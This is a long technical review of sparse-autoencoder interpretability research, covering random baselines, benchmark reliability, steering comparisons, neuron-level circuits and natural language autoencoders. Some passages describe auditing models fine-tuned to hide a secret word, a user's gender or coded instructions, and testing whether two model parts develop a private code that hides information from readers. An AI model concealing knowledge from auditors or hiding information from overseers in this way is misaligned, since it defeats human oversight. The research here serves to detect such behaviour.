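The probing score of 0.69 came from the frozen decoder and the RAVEL score of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline matched the trained SAE on both. The fully frozen versions also explained much less of the variance, at most 0.61 with JumpReLU SAEs, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE. Even the frozen decoder in the table had an advantage, because its random directions came from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. With directions drawn evenly from the whole space, it explained only 43% of the variance.

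Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. Each kind of dictionary had only three training runs, so a difference that isn't significant is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good. Many of the closest RAVEL results come from Gemma's layer 19 and from Llama, where the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, so the baselines could match the trained SAEs at those layers with almost no success of their own.

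The labelling result is harder to dismiss. The soft-frozen BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.88, close to the trained one's 0.90, and some latents in the partly frozen dictionaries had sensible descriptions, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

The best match on RAVEL came from the least constrained baseline. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its directions stay too close to their random starting points to line up with real features. They calculate a chance below one in 10³¹⁵ that any latent could point exactly at a given feature. But a direction can be useful without pointing exactly at a feature, and a geometric argument that isn't in their paper shows how close it can get.

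A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37°. Let a be a latent's starting direction and t a target at right angles to it, both of length 1. The latent can turn as far as

0.8·a + 0.6·t

which has length 1 and a similarity of 0.6 with the target. In 2,304 dimensions, the similarity between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 1/√2,304, or 0.02. A similarity of 0.6 is almost 29 times that. Among 73,728 random latents, the number in these dictionaries, the closest to a given target would start at a similarity of about 0.09 and could reach 0.67. That is just short of the 0.7 that studies of random seeds use to count two latents as the same.

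Tightening the limit shows how much this freedom affects the results. The third column applies the same geometry to each limit. The other results are again for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with all directions starting evenly spread.

| Minimum similarity with start | Largest turn | Best similarity with a target at right angles | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
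| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0° | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Letting the directions turn by just 18° recovers most of the RAVEL performance lost by freezing them. Much of the soft-frozen dictionary's success therefore comes from what its directions learned, so it isn't a fair stand-in for random directions. It still shows that a dictionary can get full marks on RAVEL with directions that match the model's features only roughly, if at all. Ordinary SAEs may be similar early in training. One JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when most of its directions had barely moved, and 86% by the end.

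An earlier abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ended by suggesting that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract on the ICML 2026 page instead concludes that current metrics are not enough to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The evidence supports the later claim much better than the earlier one.

### Tests that ignore the directions

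Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran six SAEBench tests on a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents and on two damaged versions of it. In the first, Chanin shuffled the decoder, so that every latent fired as before but added another latent's direction to the output. The second had entirely random weights and a threshold that kept the number of active latents the same.

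| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger set of tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated labelling | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Random directions with random readings fail every test by comparison, though their probing score of 0.74 could be mistaken for a weak success without the baseline. Their RAVEL score falls below 0.5 because SAEBench omits the reconstruction error when it makes the swap, so a bad dictionary damages the whole activation.

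Shuffling the decoder doesn't affect probing or labelling because both depend only on when latents fire. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, which is the only part these two tests measure. The relevant baseline is therefore an SAE with a frozen encoder, which the trained SAE clearly beats in labelling. In one-latent probing, the frozen encoder scores 0.638, about the same as plain coordinates of the residual stream, and the trained SAE scores 0.721.

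Even so, a gap between two scores is meaningful only if it is larger than the noise. Chanin repeated each test five times on a wider Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the test's random seed. When comparing two single runs of one-latent probing, a difference below 0.035 is unreliable, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 could be noise. In the version with 113 probing tasks, a difference of 0.004 is enough.

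SCR and TPP have worse problems. When 500 latents were ablated, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the true features in SynthSAEBench's artificial data, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. TPP scores at the usual setting were unrelated to how well the trained SAEs had recovered the features. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics. Both had been used as evidence that Matryoshka SAEs keep concepts apart better than other designs, and that claim now depends more on the results for absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

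Sparse probing tracked recovery on the artificial data, but only up to a point. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A dictionary can therefore get a near-perfect probing score even when its directions differ substantially from the true features.

### What a dictionary has to beat

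Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new SAE, on the same data and with several seeds, and reporting the gap on each test separately. The most informative baseline depends on the claim. Someone who claims that latents detect concepts should compare them with a frozen encoder. Someone who claims that the model learned those concepts should compare the SAE with one trained on a randomised copy of the model, and show that the latents do more than pick out particular tokens. Claims about editing should be tested against a frozen or shuffled decoder, at a layer where a supervised method scores well above 0.5. Showing that the exact directions matter would also require a dictionary that beats the soft-frozen decoder, which the trained SAEs did not do on RAVEL at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

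These baselines test averages over a dictionary, so they don't refute findings about particular latents. But researchers usually find such latents by searching through thousands, and the best of many random latents can look impressive too. A suitable check on the latents that track unknown names in Gemma would be to repeat the whole search in a frozen dictionary of the same width, using the same lists of names. If the best latent there separated the names just as well and changed refusals just as strongly, the original result would still be evidence about Gemma, but not that training the dictionary had helped.

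## Do dictionaries detect and steer behaviour better than simpler tools?

Researchers can usually detect a concept or change a model's behaviour without a dictionary, by using a well-written prompt or a linear probe trained on a few hundred labelled examples. Either takes far fewer resources than training an SAE. When researchers have known in advance which concept they wanted, these tools have mostly matched or beaten SAEs. Dictionaries look more useful for finding concepts that nobody had specified, although simpler methods have often found the same ones.

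### Harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results from testing SAEs on a task that matters outside interpretability research. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, whether or not the model refused them. They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few latents should have to rely on the main concepts, whereas a linear probe that reads the whole activation can pick up any quirk that happens to separate the training examples.

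The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested for generalisation on 3,850 others from different datasets. The test prompts included harmful requests worded to look innocent and harmless ones worded to look harmful, in ways that didn't appear in training. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new kinds. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, and they worked on familiar kinds of prompt but did clearly worse on new ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

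Some of the gap comes from information that the SAE discards. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions, it scored 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 lower on new kinds. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed most of this loss.

Smith and colleagues are unsure what explains the rest. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the dictionary may lack some of the relevant concepts. An SAE can also have clean latents for misleading cues, in which case a probe limited to a few latents can still rely on those cues. Because the linear probe was almost perfect, this test could show whether SAEs matched it but not whether they could do better.

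### A wider set of detection tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE probe used 16 or 128 latents, selected by the same rule as in SAEBench's sparse-probing test. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained directly on activations, including logistic regression, the usual form of linear probe.

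Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved test scores. They chose a method for each task using separate validation data, because reporting the best of many SAE probes on the test data would make SAEs look better than they are. With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

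The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data were poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage on average in any of these conditions, even though the procedure chose them for as many as 40 tasks.

They also did worse than logistic regression on most of eight tasks in which the test prompts differed from the training prompts. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for English but didn't indicate that the latent would miss the phrase in French.

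An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in a text. Its baseline probes used the highest value of each residual stream coordinate across the text, which works poorly because those coordinates are arbitrary. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this SAE method on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. After they trained a competing probe that learns which tokens to use, the SAE share fell to 8.7%.

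### AxBench

For steering, the main comparison is by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, and steered the chat models with each concept while they answered ordinary instructions. A language model graded every reply 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept (C), how well it followed the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

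score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any grade is 0, the whole score is 0. A fluent, relevant reply that ignores the concept therefore scores 0, and so does incoherent text full of the concept. A fluent reply that includes the concept but only partly follows the instruction gets grades of 2, 1 and 2, and scores 1.5.

The alternatives to SAEs learned from up to 144 synthetic examples per concept. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and steers by adding the result to the model's activations. LoRA fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, a new method, trains a single direction for both detection and steering. The table shows averages over the four layers. Detection is scored on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as in the DeepMind test, and ties count as half a win.

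| Method | Detection | Steering | Steering wins against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE, latent chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
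| Word counts | 0.914 | – | – |

The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the SAE-steered replies scored zero on at least one of the three grades. Prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions, but difference-in-means also beat the SAEs, and it requires computing only two averages.

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from bad labels. Each concept was Neuronpedia's automatic label for a latent, and the SAE used that same latent to detect the concept. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which is about the same as counting words. They accept that part of the SAEs' result is explained by the labels, which tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

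Better detection did not lead to better steering, either for SAEs or for other methods. The linear probe, for example, was among the best methods at detection but one of the worst at steering.

### Latents chosen from Stack Exchange tags

If bad labels were holding SAEs back, better labels should improve steering too. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this in May 2026 with posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They counted a latent as predicting a tag if it fired on more than a certain fraction of a post's tokens, and scored how well these predictions matched the real tags. They dropped rarely used tags, as well as latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 highest-scoring pairs of latent and tag. For each pair, they tried 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions.

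On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still did better overall, but it lost most of its lead in including the concept. So latents with good labels can have a strong effect that matches those labels. Dropping the filter for effects on output made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement comes from matching latents to tags.

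The comparison with LoRA is less reliable because Jørgensen and Hansen used the published LoRA score, which came from different concepts and layers. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on AxBench's concepts, probably because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. A fair test would train LoRA and difference-in-means on the same tags.

Supervised selection also limits what the experiment can show. Training still found the directions without labels, so good steering is evidence that an unsupervised dictionary contains useful directions. But the labelled posts used to find the right latent could also be used to compute a difference-in-means direction, so the result doesn't show that a dictionary saves any labelling. Keeping only the best 50 pairs also restricts the test to concepts that some latent matches well, whereas a person who wants to steer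 toward a particular topic may find that no latent matches it. Wu and colleagues also used labelled examples to pick latents, but for concepts fixed beforehand, and steering didn't improve.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model and recommend it for research rather than products. Researchers can use it to confirm that a latent's label describes what the latent causes, not just a pattern in one dataset.

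### Do better labels mean better steering?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked whether dictionaries with better label scores also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of five designs, six sparsity levels and three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B). They scored labels with SAEBench and steering with AxBench, using 100 latents per SAE.

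Kendall's τ measures this agreement by comparing the SAEs two at a time. Ignoring ties, it is the share of pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Here τ was 0.298, so the dictionary with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of 50, and was absent or slightly negative at an L0 of 520 or more. Both scores are averages over whole dictionaries, so they don't show whether a well-labelled latent steers better than a poorly labelled one in the same dictionary.

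Wang and colleagues then looked for latents that steer well. They amplified each latent, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, and favoured latents that caused large changes. This raised the average steering score for Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, while the best earlier selection method reached 0.233. The abstract gives the average improvement over that method as 52.52%, but it is about 30% when calculated from the scores reported for the three models. Wang and colleagues also kept whichever group of latents steered best for each SAE, which probably makes the gains look larger than they would be on new tests.

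The paper measured a correlation of −0.07 between interpretability and the percentage gain from this selection. The abstract describes this as the correlation between interpretability and usefulness vanishing after selection. However, if selection raises one SAE's score from 0.1 to 0.3 and another's from 0.2 to 0.4, the second gains less in percentage terms but still steers better. The result therefore doesn't show that, after selection, interpretable dictionaries steer no better than others.

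### A coffee latent that fires on coffins

Templeton and colleagues' demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet had made steering look dependable. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried similar experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope dictionaries and reproduced the basic results. A latent in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly the more closely a sentence was related to coffee. Amplifying it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. More abstract latents, such as one for regret and sadness, also behaved as their labels suggested.

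Other labels were wrong. A latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". The latent worked as a control, but for a string of letters rather than the drink. Steering exposed an error that someone reading only texts about coffee would have missed. A latent supposedly for exposure to hazards fired just as readily on exposure in photography.

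The useful steering strength also varied between latents and between layers. Steering tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and had little effect in late ones. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so their results don't show how common such errors are. They argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people plan to rely on steering for safety. They also argue that researchers should focus more on predicting and controlling what models write than on interpreting their internal representations.

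### Flaws in datasets

Dictionaries were more useful for finding problems that researchers hadn't anticipated. While preparing the harmful-intent test, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by learning punctuation. They removed this and other formatting differences before training any of the probes they reported, so the linear probes also benefited from the dictionary. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone unless they had also read through the data.

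Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries and then tried to repeat them without a dictionary. One of their datasets was meant for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's. A latent that fired mainly on full stops separated the two with a score of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it also responded most to punctuation, which revealed the same flaw in the dataset.

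In another case, a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of the 1,000 sentences checked. Logistic regression also gave reason to suspect that some labels were wrong.

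On sentences where the vote and the labels disagreed, the latent matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. But the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. Some of its advantage may come from disagreeing with the labels more often.

A dictionary is still convenient for this work because it can separate several flaws that a probe would blend into one direction. The SAE can come from a different model than the one that will use the data. Smith and colleagues suggest inspecting a dataset with a Gemma 2 SAE before training something based on a larger model.

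### A secret word in Gemma 2 9B

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, tested whether dictionaries can uncover information a model has been trained to conceal. They fine-tuned 20 copies of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about its own secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so each model had to infer it from the hints.

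To find the word, they ran a Gemma Scope dictionary on layer 32 while the model gave hints, took the latents with the highest average activation, and converted them into words. They compared this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to an activation partway through the network to show which tokens the model is likely to predict. The table gives the share of the 20 models whose word each method found in at least one of ten attempts.

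| Method | One guess per attempt | Five guesses per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | – |
| Best black-box prompting method | 70% | – |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | – |
| Logit lens | 35% | 75% |
| SAE latents | 35% | 55% |

SAE latents did much better than direct questions but no better than the logit lens, which needs no extra training. Even with five guesses per attempt, they found fewer words than a second model that read only the hints. Cywiński and colleagues don't expect guessing from hints to work on a model with a more serious secret, and they point out that the logit lens is well suited to single-token secrets.

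For a model whose secret word was "smile", the token comparison in *Diff Mining* found related tokens such as "selfies", but not "smile" itself.

In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) added a Gemma model that secretly knew the user's gender and a version of Llama 3.3 70B that followed coded instructions. They also mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the Gemma models' training data, to avoid the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in activations. In an earlier draft without this extra chat, methods that read activations had looked unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. The original 20 models were also trained without it, so their results probably overstate how well the logit lens and the SAE work.

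The new test gave a small language model, acting as an auditor, one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one tool. On ordinary questions, descriptions of active latents generally helped the auditor guess the secret. Descriptions of latents active in the model before fine-tuning helped little or not at all, so the useful signal came from the fine-tuning. Lists of tokens helped more than descriptions of latents, probably because the secrets were specific. When the auditor's questions were directly about the secret, the best black-box methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and coded-instruction models. Reading activations helped less because a model can refuse such a question without representing the secret in its activations.

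### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the negative results come from detection and steering, where the researcher supplies the concept, while the promising ones come from tasks where the researcher is trying to find it. For example, a researcher might ask which qualities of a headline predict how many readers click on it, or which themes in speeches to the US Congress predict the speaker's party.

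To find out what makes people click on headlines, for example, a researcher can encode the headlines with an SAE, find the latents whose activity best predicts clicks, and read their labels. One latent might be labelled "protests or actions of dissent". A linear probe can also predict clicks, but it gives a single set of weights with no labels to show what they respond to. Peng and colleagues think this ability to list candidate concepts is the SAE's real advantage. They say SAEs do badly on known concepts because a reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the activation it came from, and because prompting is hard to beat on models trained to follow instructions.

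The distinction fits much of the evidence, including the crosscoder comparison of Llama and Qwen. The argument that dictionaries beat the alternatives at discovery is weaker. The auditor did not know the secret word in advance, yet simpler methods found it more often than dictionaries did. Ordinary probes also exposed the flaws in both datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, though only after an SAE had indicated where to look. For headlines and speeches, an SAE has to compete with clustering the texts or prompting a language model for hypotheses. Success there would also provide little evidence about a model's internal variables.

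### What researchers concluded

Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give basic SAE research a lower priority. The harmful-intent result alone would not have persuaded them, but they also cited AxBench, the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and known faults such as feature absorption. They argued that if SAEs were a large advance, it should be easier to find important tasks on which they beat simple methods. They still expected SAEs to help people explore puzzling behaviour in models, but thought the field had probably put too much effort into them. They planned to work on comparing models, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on reasoning models.

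Samuel Marks, lead author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, questioned what the probing results prove about dictionaries. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better, because a probe on a few good concepts has no guaranteed advantage over one that reads the whole activation. If a baseline that matches SAEs is another interpretability method, he thinks SAEs deserve less of the credit, but if the baseline explains nothing, he thinks the task needed less interpretability than people thought. He counts most linear probes as baselines that explain nothing, since people use them as classifiers without examining what direction they found.

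A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs. Linear probes found a direction for harmful intent that generalised almost perfectly, so a dictionary meant to list the model's concepts should have come close to matching that performance. If harmful intent isn't one of the model's basic concepts, even a good dictionary may not isolate what safety researchers need.

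They also disagreed about where dictionaries could be most valuable. Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unanticipated problems. He hopes for more from cases where people know what is wrong but can't collect the examples needed to train a probe for it. SHIFT, the method for removing gender cues from a classifier, was meant for this situation. The success of simply deleting gendered words has made him less confident that SHIFT will work on harder cases. Another participant doubted that the situation would arise often, since a team willing to put that much effort into interpretability could instead create the missing data.

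## Are there better units than dictionary features?

A dictionary is a second model that researchers train to describe a language model, so its latents depend on its own loss and random seed as well as on the language model. Four alternatives start instead from the language model's neurons, written descriptions of its activations, the average effect of a direction on its output, or its weights. They still have to pass the same tests as dictionaries. A second attempt should find the same units, random units should do worse, and editing a unit should change the model's behaviour in the predicted way.

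### Did researchers give up on neurons too early?

Researchers turned to dictionaries partly because neurons looked uninterpretable. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Nick Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread the evidence and that people can understand most neurons directly.

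Much of the case for better units comes from image models. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, and superposition became the usual explanation. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This held for versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds. Superposition would instead predict neurons that combine unrelated things.

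The main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation in these models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Cammarata counts the two directions, or poles, separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect further, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

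Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. An imaginative reader can also connect almost any two topics. A control would be to mix texts that activate two different neurons and see how often raters still find a single job. If raters often did, the 90% figure would mean little.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes this work as controversial. Readable neurons wouldn't disprove superposition, which is one reason for caution. An older forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, points out that a neuron can respond to several things without any superposition, for example when features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with neurons. Superposition is also possible when each neuron has exactly one job.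 Llama 3.1 8B has 112 neurons for every dimension of its residual stream, so the output directions of such neurons would still have to overlap unless most of them wrote the same things. Readable neurons could therefore replace a dictionary for the feed-forward blocks while leaving the residual stream as hard to read as before.

### Goodfire's tests on a Qwen model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Cammarata co-wrote, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. To find out how many neurons matter at a time, the researchers first ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In the case described earlier, replacing a single layer of Gemma 2 2B with a Gemma Scope reconstruction raised loss by 3.7%, though the two models differ. The remaining 7.8% of neurons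 in the Qwen model probably still number in the thousands.

A calculation that isn't in the study suggests that random directions would probably do much worse. Randomly rotating a layer's neuron activations gives new coordinates that follow a bell curve, and deleting the weakest 92.2% of them would remove about 62% of the total squared activation.

Tigges and colleagues then looked at neurons that respond to several things. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes. For each neuron's strong activations, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, then grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". For a neuron like the Colorado one, neurons for place names might drive the first mode and neurons for weather the second. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly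 all of their effect.

This explains how a model can use an ambiguous neuron, since later neurons also take input from the other active neurons. But someone who sees only the neuron's activation can't tell which mode produced it, so the unit with a single meaning is the neuron plus its circuit, which is more complicated than the neuron alone.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the study tested in three ways:

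- **Detection:** a judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation:** a model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the predicted values into the network undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
- **Writing:** a model used the description to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

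The detection score has the same weakness as label scores for latents, because random text rarely includes near misses. The simulation result is better evidence because it measures whether the description captures the activations that the model depends on, so a label that was too broad or too narrow would score lower. But to show that neurons are better units than latents, researchers would have to run the same procedure on latents, with agents that spend as much effort on each description.

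### How many neurons does a circuit need?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons directly with dictionaries. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the Llama Scope SAEs on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked neurons by estimated importance on 300 pairs of sentences. They then kept only the top-ranked neurons, set all the others to their average values, and tested the model on 40 new pairs. The main score is

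faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (whole model − baseline)

where each term is the model's preference for the right verb, and the baseline has every neuron at its average. If the preference is 5 in the whole model, 1 at baseline and 4.8 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the opposite test, averaging the circuit's neurons and leaving the rest alone, which should remove the preference.

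About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, roughly the same as the number of SAE latents needed. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs for two reasons. First, they treated the coordinates of a feed-forward block's output as its neurons, although the nonlinear function acts on the values inside the block. Switching to those inner values made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they estimated importance with a noisier method, which averages slopes over several intermediate activations. Arora and colleagues instead held the nonlinear parts of the model fixed and calculated one slope, which closed the remaining gap.

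The "neurons" in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark were coordinates of the residual stream, so its results don't show how feed-forward neurons would perform.

A circuit can be small even if its individual neurons are hard to interpret. Fereidouni and colleagues found that SAE latents separate concepts better than neurons do in Gemma 2 2B. This is compatible with Arora and colleagues' result if a concept is spread over a few dozen neurons. Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, but Arora and colleagues also studied a harder one, tracing how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as mapping a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering them.

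Neurons are more stable than dictionary features. They are already part of the model, so they don't depend on a dictionary's training seed and have no reconstruction error. Their descriptions can still vary, because another agent may describe the same neuron differently.

### Turning an activation into sentences

A latent's label is fixed in advance, so a dictionary can't describe a situation for which it has no latent. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead writes a new description for each activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the language model:

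- The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to produce the original activation.

If h is the activation and z is the description, training minimises

loss = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer can't because it outputs discrete words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer instead, by sampling several descriptions of the same activation and making the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

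This loss does not require the description to be readable. When the team started from unmodified copies of the model, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. They therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of a passage. For Gemma 3 27B, the reconstructions explained 38% of the variance in the activations after this first stage. Reinforcement learning raised the figure to 71% in a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

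The summaries may influence the results more than that increase suggests. On one classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, the verbalizer's descriptions gave 83% accuracy before reinforcement learning and 86% after. On that test, the descriptions already contained most of the useful information once the verbalizer had learned to imitate summaries.

Anthropic released trained NLAs for several open-weight models. A comment in the Hacker News thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists them as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia hosts NLAs that people can try without running the models themselves.

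### Which sentences can a reader trust?

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description included a source that the passage didn't mention. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

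The reconstructor provides another check on claims, because deleting a claim that reflects the activation should make the reconstruction worse. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

The two parts might also develop a private code that hides information from readers in the exact wording. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence against such a code.

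These checks cover what the text says, while people mostly want to know what the model is doing with it. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer something from an activation that the original model never worked out. Editing offers a partial test. The team took a description of an activation from a poem and changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and other words to match. They reconstructed activations from both versions and steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference:

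h_new = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖, where Δ = reconstructor(edited) − reconstructor(original)

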